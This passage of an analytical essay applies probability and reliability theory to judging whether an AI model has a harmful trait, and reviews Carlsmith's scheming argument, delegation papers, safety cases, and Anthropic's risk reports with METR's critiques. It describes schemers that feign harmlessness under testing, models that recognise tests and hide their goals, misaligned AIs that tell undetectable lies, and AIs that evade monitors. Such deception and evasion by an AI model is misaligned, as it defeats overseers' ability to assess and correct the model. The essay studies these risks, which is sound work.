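0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 73%

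If the second kind of model fails once in 1,000 real uses but never during a test, both kinds are certain to pass. Clean tests are then no evidence about which kind the model is, and the probability that it never fails stays at 50%. The table shows how this probability depends on how often a harmful model would show the trait during testing.

| Clean tests | Once in 1,000 tests | Once in 10,000 tests | Never under test |
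|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | 52% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 57% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 73% | 50% |

Even an unintelligent system can behave differently under test. Carlsmith quotes an account of an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to keep evolving simulated organisms from replicating too fast. His program moved each mutant to a separate test environment, measured its replication rate there, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and resume outside it. Ofria then randomised the test environment's inputs to make it harder to detect, and the organisms evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so that some of them still passed. A capable AI model might also understand the test and want to pass it.

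The developer in the running example may not know whether the trait would show under test. Suppose p is 2%, and a model with the trait has an even chance of being a kind that shows it once in 1,000 tests or a kind that never shows it under test. After 1,000 clean tests p falls to about 1.4%. More clean tests can rule out the kind that shows the trait, but p never falls below

0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01%

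because the hidden kind keeps its original 1%. The break-even value is 0.99%, so the developer should hold the model back after any number of clean tests of this sort. If every model with the trait showed it once in 1,000 tests, the first 1,000 clean tests would have brought p down to 0.74%, and the developer could have released the model.

### Possibly perfect software

Engineers consider it a serious possibility that some simple programs never fail, so giving "never fails" a probability of 50% is less generous than it may seem. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use the example of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It has two separate channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought they could show that this much code had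 no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have been possible to claim that its design had no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that its design will never cause it to fail, however long it is in use.

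Multiplying the two channels' failure rates is the wrong way to estimate how often both fail together. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each channel then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. Multiplying those rates gives one joint failure in a million demands. But even if the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both will fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of all demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many.

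Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by multiplying the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Their bound is

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fact about the whole channel, not about the present demand. If we already know p_A, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail this time, so we can multiply p_A by p_B. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1%, the probability that the system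 fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

The 1% is harder to interpret because B already exists and is either perfect or imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that a frequency is less natural here than for p_A. They suggest treating B's program as a random selection from all possible programs, where the chance of each depends on the problem and on how the engineers develop and check their work. Then p_B is the share of such selections that would be imperfect. For AI models, this corresponds to the share of training runs that produce a harmful model.

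Littlewood and Rushby count both p_A and p_B as aleatory, while the assessors' uncertainty about the two values is epistemic. They represent this uncertainty by the assessors' degrees of belief about the possible pairs of values. The assessors' bound on system failure is then the average of p_A × p_B, weighted by those beliefs. To estimate p_B in practice, Littlewood and Rushby ask more directly how strongly the assessors believe that there is at least one demand on which this particular channel fails.

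Evidence about this particular program can make that belief differ from the share for the process, as it did for the flagged fuse. If an independent expert examines the program, Littlewood and Rushby could count the examination as part of the process, because their selection depends on checking as well as development. But each new piece of evidence would then define a narrower process, as each new detail about the missing woman defined a narrower class for the pension fund.

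One can also read the bound as evidential from the start. It then requires that the assessors' probability that A fails wouldn't change if they learned that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby warn that this may not hold. For example, seeing A fail in testing might make assessors suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would lower their confidence in B as well. Suppose the assessors think it equally likely that the developers did or didn't understand the requirements. If the developers did, p_A is 0.1% and p_B is 1%. If they didn't, p_A is 1% and p_B is 19%. The averages, 0.55% and 10%, multiply to 0.055%, but the average of the two products is about 0.096%, nearly twice as much.

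For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that any such fault always makes the system fail. The bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which with the earlier figures gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Improving either channel can't bring the total below C.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, worked out what assessors can claim without saying how their beliefs about the two channels are related. Suppose they are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 10 million, but the guaranteed bound on the probability of system failure is about 5%. This is because the two 5% doubts might coincide, and in the worst case A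 then always fails and B is certainly imperfect. If the assessors are also certain that p_A is at most 1 in 1,000 and p_B at most 1 in 10, the bound improves to 1 in 100,000, so almost all of the 5% came from higher values that they hadn't ruled out.

An AI developer could use a similar arrangement, with the model as channel A and a simple safeguard as channel B, such as a rule that blocks every payment above a fixed amount. The assumption that an imperfect B always fails when A does is pessimistic for a nuclear plant, but more realistic for a model that can wait for the cases its safeguard misses. However, many safeguards for AI models are themselves neural networks, and no one can credibly claim that a neural network is perfect. The developer would then again have two failure rates and couldn't simply multiply them.

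### When caution misfires

A worst-case assumption can lead to overly optimistic conclusions. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examined what happens when assessors keep Littlewood and Rushby's assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, and then learn from the channels' test results. Under this assumption, a single demand on which A fails and B works proves that B is perfect, so the assessors would become certain that the whole system will never fail. Popov confirms that the assumption remains cautious as long as neither channel fails in testing, but it can become much too optimistic after a failure.

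Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, similarly stress that a set of starting probabilities is cautious only relative to particular observations and a particular claim. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, therefore searches for the worst case separately for each question. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges. Many complete probability distributions fit these beliefs. The method updates them all on the test results and reports the least favourable answer, so it is a version of the worst-case rule for imprecise probabilities.

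In one example, the assessor wants to be about 99% confident that a program will handle the next 46 demands without a failure. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally probable, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. Suppose the assessor keeps only two parts of that starting belief, a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000 and a probability of 1 in 10,000 that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst distribution consistent with both requires 46,861 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs along the way, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The first calculation therefore required fewer demands mostly because of details of the starting belief that the assessor might not have been able to defend.

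The method also applies to programs that may be perfect. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% probability to "never fails" and has no view about the failure rate if the program does fail. After 1,000 clean uses, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a probability of at least 83% that the next 1,000 will also be clean. The probability is lowest when the other 50% is on a failure rate of about 1 in 1,100. The earlier example used 1 in 1,000, so it was almost as pessimistic as possible about the next 1,000 uses.

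Over a longer future, the failure rate that produces the worst case is lower. A program that fails once in 10 million uses would almost certainly pass 1,000 tests and then fail at least once in a billion uses. For an unlimited future, the guaranteed probability of no failure is therefore the original 50%, however many tests the program has passed. The assessor can raise it only by giving a reason to think that an imperfect program would fail more often than some minimum rate.

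This matters for anyone who wants to conclude from tests that a model lacks a trait altogether, even if the model behaves the same in tests and in use. The calculation also assumes that every demand has the same probability of failure, independent of the others. A model that recognises tests departs very far from this assumption, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures can have a large effect on the results.

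### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a system, and each has a 1% probability of failing this year. If the copies fail independently, the expected number of failures is 10. The expected number is also 10 if there is instead a 1% probability that all the copies share a defect that will make them fail this year, and a 99% probability that none will fail.

| | Independent failures | Shared defect |
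|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Probability of more than 20 | 0.15% | 1% |
| Probability of all 1,000 failing | Practically zero | 1% |

If each failure causes the same loss of utility and the losses add up, both cases have the same expected utility. But working copies can often take over from broken ones, which is impossible if they all fail together. Suppose each failure causes a loss of 1, and a total failure causes an extra loss of 100,000. The expected loss from independent failures is still 10, while the expected loss from the shared defect is 10 + 1% × 100,000 = 1,010.

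The two cases also call for different tests. If failures are independent, the company learns nothing about the other 900 copies by checking 100, and it should still expect about 9 of those 900 to fail. If all the copies share a defect that shows up on inspection, the company only needs to check one. For copies of an AI model, H would be a shared defect, though their ordinary mistakes on unrelated requests may be closer to independent.

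Backup systems don't always protect against shared faults. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that was flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers managed the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one that seemed healthier was in control. Both had known faults, and the one in control couldn't send commands to the pumps. Another computer monitored the fuel levels independently, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a single mistake about how to judge a computer's health, which affected both the fuel control and the warning.

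Popov considers the evidence overwhelming that assessors can't assume two programs will fail independently, even when separate teams wrote them. Someone who buys AI models from two companies should be equally careful, since the companies may have used similar methods and much of the same data.

### Counting the possible schemers

Without good statistics on training runs, people have tried to estimate the probability of a harmful trait by reasoning about training itself. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, does this for scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He considers models that pursue goals coherently, understand their own situation, and are somewhat more capable than people. He estimates a probability of about 25% that such a model would be a schemer if it were trained with current basic methods on varied, long real-world tasks.

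His argument starts from the range of goals a model could have. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming will get a high reward only if it wants gold coins, the reward itself, or something very similar. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or staples, because it would collect the coins anyway to stay in a position to get what it wants. So if scheming works as a strategy, more of the possible goals that lead to a high reward belong to schemers than to other models.

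The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, concludes that training will therefore select a schemer, other things being equal. This claim about what training tends to produce doesn't follow from the count. Developers train models by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve performance. This procedure may be much more likely to reach some goals than others, regardless of how many there are of each kind.

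Carlsmith himself relies on a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without some reason to think that training avoids them, he gives the possibility substantial weight. This is an argument about what to believe when we know little about training. It doesn't imply that any particular share of training runs would produce schemers, and Carlsmith admits that it is not especially principled.

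Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope attacked both versions in an essay for the blog AI Optimists. They compare scheming with overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples but does badly on new ones. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems, and it learned to solve new ones. A counting argument implies that it should have overfit, because almost all the functions that get those 992 right get most of the others wrong.

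Networks can overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training examples but little better than guessing on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks trained in the ordinary way. Belrose and Pope conclude that the functions gradient descent produces aren't a random sample of all those that fit the training data.

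That is strong evidence about what training tends to produce, and it defeats the strict argument, but it is weaker evidence against the hazy one. Replying to the essay, Carlsmith imagines a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to expect the cinema instead, but Carlsmith doesn't think this is much reason to change our minds about the restaurant. In the same way, he thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had seen the results.

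The restaurants also show the weakness in his position. Giving each restaurant the same probability makes it 91% likely that Bob ate Chinese food, while giving each cuisine the same probability makes it 33%. Carlsmith noticed this problem in his 2023 report, which is why he speaks only of "substantial weight" and doesn't derive a probability from the count. Belrose and Pope think the problem is a reason to reject the principle of indifference altogether. Carlsmith answers that they need another way to explain cases like a murder in a town of 1,000 people, where it seems right to give each resident a low probability of guilt before there is any evidence.

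Belrose and Pope also question whether models have goals that one could count. In their view, talk of a model's goals summarises patterns in its behaviour, and nothing in the network has to correspond to a separate goal. This claim is about what the trait is, so it comes before any question about the trait's probability. It would make schemers harder to count by their goals, but it matters less for H, which is a disposition to behave in a certain way.

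Other parts of the dispute are about training. Carlsmith thinks schemers might have slightly simpler goals, which would save capacity, but would also have to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to rebel. In a rough calculation, representing a more complicated goal uses at most a millionth of a large model's weights, while the extra reasoning uses about a thousandth of its computation. He therefore expects the reasoning to use more resources than the simpler goal saves, which is a reason to think that training works against schemers. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees an opportunity. If experiments confirmed these tendencies, the results would be better evidence than any count.

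Belrose and Pope end by putting the probability that future systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. This is a claim about what to believe, and the failure of the counting argument isn't enough to support it, because refuting a reason to expect something doesn't show that it is very unlikely. Suppose they are 98% sure that training hardly ever produces schemers, but think that if they are wrong, a quarter of training runs would produce them. Their probability should then be at least 2% × 25% = 0.5%, five times their figure. To defend 0.1%, they would have to be extremely confident in their account of training.

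Carlsmith's 25% is also a degree of belief, and people with very different views about training could share it. One person could be sure that a quarter of such training runs produce schemers, while another could be 25% confident that nearly all of them do and 75% confident that almost none do. Both would give a 25% probability that the next model is a schemer. If it turned out to be one, the first person would still give 25% for the model after it, but the second would be almost certain that that model was a schemer too. The second person's situation is like that of the company with a possible shared defect, except that the defect would be in the training method and would affect everyone who used it.

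If H were the claim that this model is a schemer, a developer could start from Carlsmith's 25% or Belrose and Pope's 0.1% instead of the 2% used earlier. At 0.1%, the developer would release the model without testing it. But if the model were given the earlier test and failed, the probability would rise to 1.6% and the developer should hold it back. At 25%, the developer would need three independent passes to get below the break-even value. Those passes would help only if the test's 80% detection rate also held for schemers, and Carlsmith describes a schemer as pretending to be harmless on any test meant to reveal its motives.

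## How the risk of a particular AI model is stated and disputed

A developer who can't get p below the break-even value can shelve the model, or let it make some decisions and leave others to people. Two papers from 2025 work out when the second option is sensible if nobody knows whether the AI shares its users' aims.

### Delegating on one's own beliefs

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a person, the principal, who can choose for herself or let an AI, the agent, choose for her. She assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and each state includes what the agent believes and wants. The model requires only her beliefs about the agent's values, even if those values are already settled. It assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true of neural networks.

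In universal delegation, the principal is willing to hand over any decision whatever. If the two share the same values, a theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues gives the exact condition. For every quantity X and every threshold t, she must satisfy

E(X | the agent expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

So if she learns that the agent expects a cargo to fetch at least £1 million, she has to expect at least that much too.

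The condition for universal delegation is stricter if the principal and agent may have different values. The agent must prefer one act to another whenever the principal would if she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is wide. If there is any positive probability that the agent ranks two acts in the wrong order, some possible decision will depend on those two acts, and the principal shouldn't delegate that decision. A developer who puts the probability of a harmful trait at 0.1% therefore can't justify universal delegation.

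Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. In an example from the paper, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it shut if she decides on her own. Bob sees one of the three amounts that aren't in the box. But he values gains and losses by their square roots, so he treats the four amounts as −20, 5, 10 and 15.

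| Amount Bob rules out | His average for the rest | His choice | Alice's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$400 | 10 | Open | $116.67 |
| $25 | 1.67 | Open | −$25 |
| $100 | 0 | Leave shut | $0 |
| $225 | −1.67 | Leave shut | $0 |

Alice would disagree with Bob's choice in the second row. Even so, delegating is worth $22.92 to her on average, and choosing for herself is worth nothing. A Bob who shared her values would be worth $29.17, so his different values cost her $6.25. (Herrmann and colleagues have her pay Bob a fee of $50 and conclude that she should still delegate. On these figures the fee is more than even a perfectly aligned Bob would be worth.)

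An AI may also face decisions that a person would never face, which the paper calls a difference in reach. In another example, Bob and Alice have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can open two boxes that Alice can't, and both boxes always pay. His average result is 1.9 per box and hers is about 0.67. Greater reach can just as easily make results worse, since a model with access to a payment system can lose money that a model limited to giving advice can't.

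Releasing a model is more like the second kind of delegation than the first, because the developer can accept some bad decisions if the good ones outweigh them. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn from experience which decisions to delegate, but note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### Planning for a friend or an enemy

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) begins with best and worst cases instead of probabilities. In its example, a hospital knows what share of its patients a risky treatment would help, but not which ones. It can tell an AI another attribute of each patient, such as diet, and ask how that relates to the need for treatment. Treating a patient correctly is worth 1, treating one wrongly −1, and not treating 0. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one tells the most harmful lie that fits the hospital's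 existing figures, since the hospital would catch any other.

Suppose 30% of patients need the treatment, and the attribute picks out 10% of patients. At best, all of those need it and the hospital gains 0.1 per patient. At worst, none of them do and it loses 0.1. A lying AI can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 90%, because treating them would be worthwhile only if at least half of them needed it, and the hospital knows that only 30% of all patients do. So the hospital can limit the harm by limiting how many patients the AI can affect.

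If the hospital gives the worst case a weight of α and lets the AI affect a share q of patients, the result is worth

(1 − α)q − αq = (1 − 2α)q

If α is above a half, this is negative for every q, so the hospital should tell the AI nothing. If α is below a half, the hospital should tell the AI enough to pick out everyone who needs treatment.

That result holds when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment. In between, a dishonest AI can mislead the hospital more. If 40% need treatment and the attribute splits patients 40 to 60, the AI can claim that two thirds of the larger group need it when none of them do. The hospital would lose 0.6, compared with a possible gain of 0.4. It should then take this risk only if α is below a third. For α between a third and a half, it should use an attribute that picks out just under 20% of patients.

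Fudenberg and Liang note that α can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned, which turns their rule into expected utility. This reading is a little strained because, when few patients need treatment, the best case also assumes that the attribute picks out the right patients, and the worst case that it picks out the wrong ones, which is a fact about the patients and not the AI. The cut-off of a half also depends on assuming that a wrong treatment does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm were a hundred times the benefit, the cut-off for a small group of patients would be 1/101, the same as the developer's 0.99%.

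Anyone applying either paper to a real system has to supply their own probability that the system is misaligned, or at least a weight used in the same way.

### Confidence in a safety case

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers defend a system with a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Several AI developers have adopted the idea.

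Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify part of a safety case meant to show that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. This part is the claim that if the system enabled a new type of attack, the developer would detect this and take the system offline within seven days. They break it into seven components: the evidence for each of three narrower claims, and four assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion.

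If the argument needs all seven components, and they are independent, the probability that it holds is the seven probabilities multiplied together. To be 95% confident of the conclusion with the same confidence c in each component, one needs

c⁷ = 0.95, so c ≈ 99.3%

With 95% confidence in each of seven components, overall confidence would be only about 70%. Reaching 95% overall would take about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues think that would be extremely difficult on questions like these, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

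Barrett and colleagues also try a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of about 0.7% make 5%, so the confidence needed in each component is again about 99.3%. They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but only the multiplication needs it. The probability that at least one component fails can't be greater than the sum of the separate failure probabilities, however the components are related. With 95% confidence in each, the probability that all seven hold is therefore at least 65%. It could be as high as 95% if anything that undermined one component would undermine them all.

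The probability that a safety argument is sound can be much lower than the probability that the system is safe. For example, a developer might be 95% confident in an argument that, if sound, shows that the model lacks a dangerous trait. If the probability of the trait is 2% when the argument is unsound, the overall probability of the trait is 5% × 2% = 0.1%, and the developer can release the model. But the argument might be most likely to fail because the model deceived its testers. If the probability of the trait in that case is 50%, the overall probability rises to 2.5%. The developer's 95% confidence is therefore not enough to decide whether to release the model without knowing how the argument would fail.

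Barrett and colleagues also distinguish a probability stated within a claim from confidence in the claim. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the 95% is confidence in the forecast, not part of the forecast itself. Likewise, a developer could claim with less confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, or with more confidence that the probability of serious harm is at most some small figure.

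Barrett and colleagues write the overall probability of safety as a function of these two numbers, but don't say which function. The overall probability also depends on a third number, the probability of harm if the developer's claim is wrong. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the probability of a serious attack this year is at most 0.1%. If we know nothing about the third number, the overall probability of an attack could be as high as 5.1%, since an attack might be certain if the claim is wrong. If we know the third number is at most 2%, the overall probability of an attack is at most 0.2%.

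The claim that a model lacks a trait (H) does not itself include a probability. All of the developer's uncertainty about H is therefore confidence in Barrett's sense, and someone has to supply it. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models to simulate a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. They value this method because other people can reproduce the result, though a panel can give the same wrong answer every time.

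### Evidence from before the tests

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the method. In other industries, a safety case follows a system from the start of its development until it goes out of use. The AI versions mostly concern the moment of deployment, and rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which airlines rely on because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, with tests as only one step among many.

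The critics also make the Bayesian argument that clean tests do little to lower p if a model with the trait would pass them too. Evidence about the choice of training data or what training rewarded affects p before any test, and a model can't remove that evidence by behaving well under observation. How much this evidence helps depends on how well developers understand the effects of those choices, which is far less well than engineers understand wings.

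Feakins and colleagues also argue that extreme outcomes are a problem for the usual practice in safety engineering of combining the probability of a harm with its severity. If a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they say, the severity would appear to be infinite. They turn to the principle in British safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Someone responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the burden of the next reduction would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

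This rule is workable for large harms, provided the developer can put a finite figure on them. In the running example, lowering p from 0.5% to 0.4% is worth about 1 unit to the developer, so it should pay for a precaution that costs 1, and perhaps for one that costs 3, but not for one that costs 100. If the harm were infinite, any reduction in p would justify any expense, and the developer could never stop adding precautions.

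### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several assessments of the risk that its models will cause serious harm on their own initiative. The first, a trial run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models deployed as of summer 2025. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early 2026, and the *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a longer report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarizes it and gives the new rating.

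| Published | Coverage | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | February to July 2026 | Low |

The ratings use only words, so a reader can't tell whether going from "very low" to "low" means a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 0.5% to 3%. A developer with a break-even value of 0.99% could ignore the first change but not the second.

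They also describe a different event from H. For Opus 4.6, the risk is that the model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's April report divides this into the risk that the model attempts something harmful and the risk that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. If the first were 2% and the second 5%, the overall risk would be 0.1%. The second figure has to be the probability of success for a model that would make the attempt. A model that had hidden its aims through months of testing would probably also be better than average at avoiding monitors.

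Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers all of its models, does give a number for how much harm successful sabotage could do. It is concerned with sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, and a footnote adds that an increase of a half implies about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself. This is expected-utility reasoning, but it leaves out the probability that the sabotage happens. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm and has a probability of 2%. Sabotage that raised this to 3% would add 10,000 units of expected harm. Many people would call both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 very low probabilities for such sabotage, but the expected harm would be 10 units in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

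In the same report, Anthropic concludes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because the risks are low and the company can do considerable good. This compares expected values without giving a number for either the risks or the benefits. Anthropic also distinguishes the risk it adds to what other developers already impose from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A company has some reason to consider the first when deciding whether to release one model, but a regulator needs the second to write a rule for all companies.

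### Prior, evidence and likelihood

The argument about Opus 4.6 is easier to examine than the rating because it closely follows Bayes' theorem. Anthropic argues that the model lacks "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that it would pursue consistently in many situations. It claims that a model trained by its current methods is relatively unlikely to have such goals, that its assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them, and that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

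The first claim gives a prior probability, the second gives the evidence, and the third gives the probability of that evidence if the model had the goals. Anthropic says that no claim is enough on its own. The invented numbers in the table show why, assuming that a model without such goals always gets a clean result.

| Probability that the assessment would miss the goals | Probability of the goals after a clean result, starting from 5% | Starting from 1% |
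|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.52% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 5% | 1% |

Anthropic supports the prior mainly with its experience of earlier models. People had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of such goals, and the company considers Opus 4.6 similar in training and ability. It also had Opus 4.5 examine the tasks used in training and score each from 0 to 100 for how much it might reward seeking power. No task scored above 18, though the grader failed to run on a few. When Anthropic's researchers tried to train models with harmful goals, small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce models that pursued those goals consistently or subtly.

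This is a reference class argument, since it depends on Opus 4.6 belonging with the models before it. Anthropic says the argument won't work for every future model. In April it gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because it judged the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to be larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

The prior also depends partly on the third claim. A clean record for Opus 4.5 is reassuring only if Opus 4.5 couldn't have hidden its goals. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide never to risk getting caught, in which case months of good behaviour wouldn't show that it was safe. It thinks this is very unlikely to happen without an earlier, clumsier failure that would serve as a warning. That argument is reasonable, but if Anthropic overestimates how easily it would notice hidden goals, both its prior and its likelihood will be too favourable, which means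 moving both down and to the left in the table.

### What METR counted

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the argument. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the first two claims and with the overall rating of very low but not negligible. It marked itself "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals.

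One reason was that models can often recognise an artificial test scenario. Another was that METR knew of some less serious misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so there might be more. METR also points out that Anthropic never says how often, or in what way, it would expect a model with dangerous goals to misbehave. Without some idea of what such a model would do, nobody can say how strongly a particular set of results counts against its existence, though METR classes the omission as a minor issue.

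METR could doubt the third claim and still accept the conclusion because it had other evidence. By the time of the review, the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR says it would otherwise have been less confident. This is good evidence about the model, but it wasn't available on the day of release. So METR's agreement that the risk was very low in March doesn't mean the evidence before release was enough.

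METR drew the same distinction more sharply in a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It covers the risk that Anthropic's models could automate scientific research and so set off a catastrophe. METR accepts that this risk from Opus 4.6 is very low, but finds that Anthropic's own evidence doesn't establish this. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

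Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would have been compatible with any probability below 50%. Five people first gave a different answer, and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people give any percentage.

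METR reached its own view using its tests of the model, other information from Anthropic, and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. On an evidential reading of probability, the probability can easily be too high given the first body of evidence and very low given the second, without any change in Opus 4.6. Someone who thought the risk was a physical quantity of the model would have to say that METR had two estimates of it, one worse than the other. That is possible for a failure rate but awkward for a fixed fact about what the model can do.

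METR also questions whether full automation was the right thing to survey. An AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing anyone. Even a reliable figure of 1% for full automation would then understate the risk Anthropic had in mind.

### Revising a past risk

The August report changed Anthropic's risk rating for the past as well as the present. Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as low, up from its original rating of very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discovered its filters for blocking help with biological weapons hadn't covered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, the gap had lasted eleven months and was still open when Anthropic published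 its February report.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap itself did harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. The discovery mattered more as evidence that other problems might exist. The Next Web quotes the company as saying there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Finding a gap in one of a company's systems can greatly raise the probability of a gap in the next. Suppose outsiders are 90% confident that a company is careful, in which case each of its systems has a 1% probability of a gap, and 10% confident that it is careless, in which case the probability is 20%. Before anyone looks, the probability of a gap in any one system is 2.9%. If someone finds one, the probability that the company is careless rises to 69%, and the probability of a gap in the next system rises to about 14%.

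The new rating for February may describe how probable a catastrophe was on the evidence Anthropic had at the time, or how probable one was in February given what Anthropic has learned since. If only the second probability changed, "very low" could have been the right rating in February, like the underwriter's 2% for a ship that turned out to have sunk. But the missing filters were Anthropic's own, and it could have found the gap by checking. It hadn't considered the contractor platforms at all in its February report. The old rating therefore seems to reflect an incomplete search more than bad luck, and readers of any developer's verbal rating need to ask what the developer didn't examine.

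### Numbers and public policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say there is no reference class of similar events from which to estimate a frequency, and no established theory from which to calculate a probability. That leaves personal judgement, which they don't think gives a government enough reason to restrict what people do.

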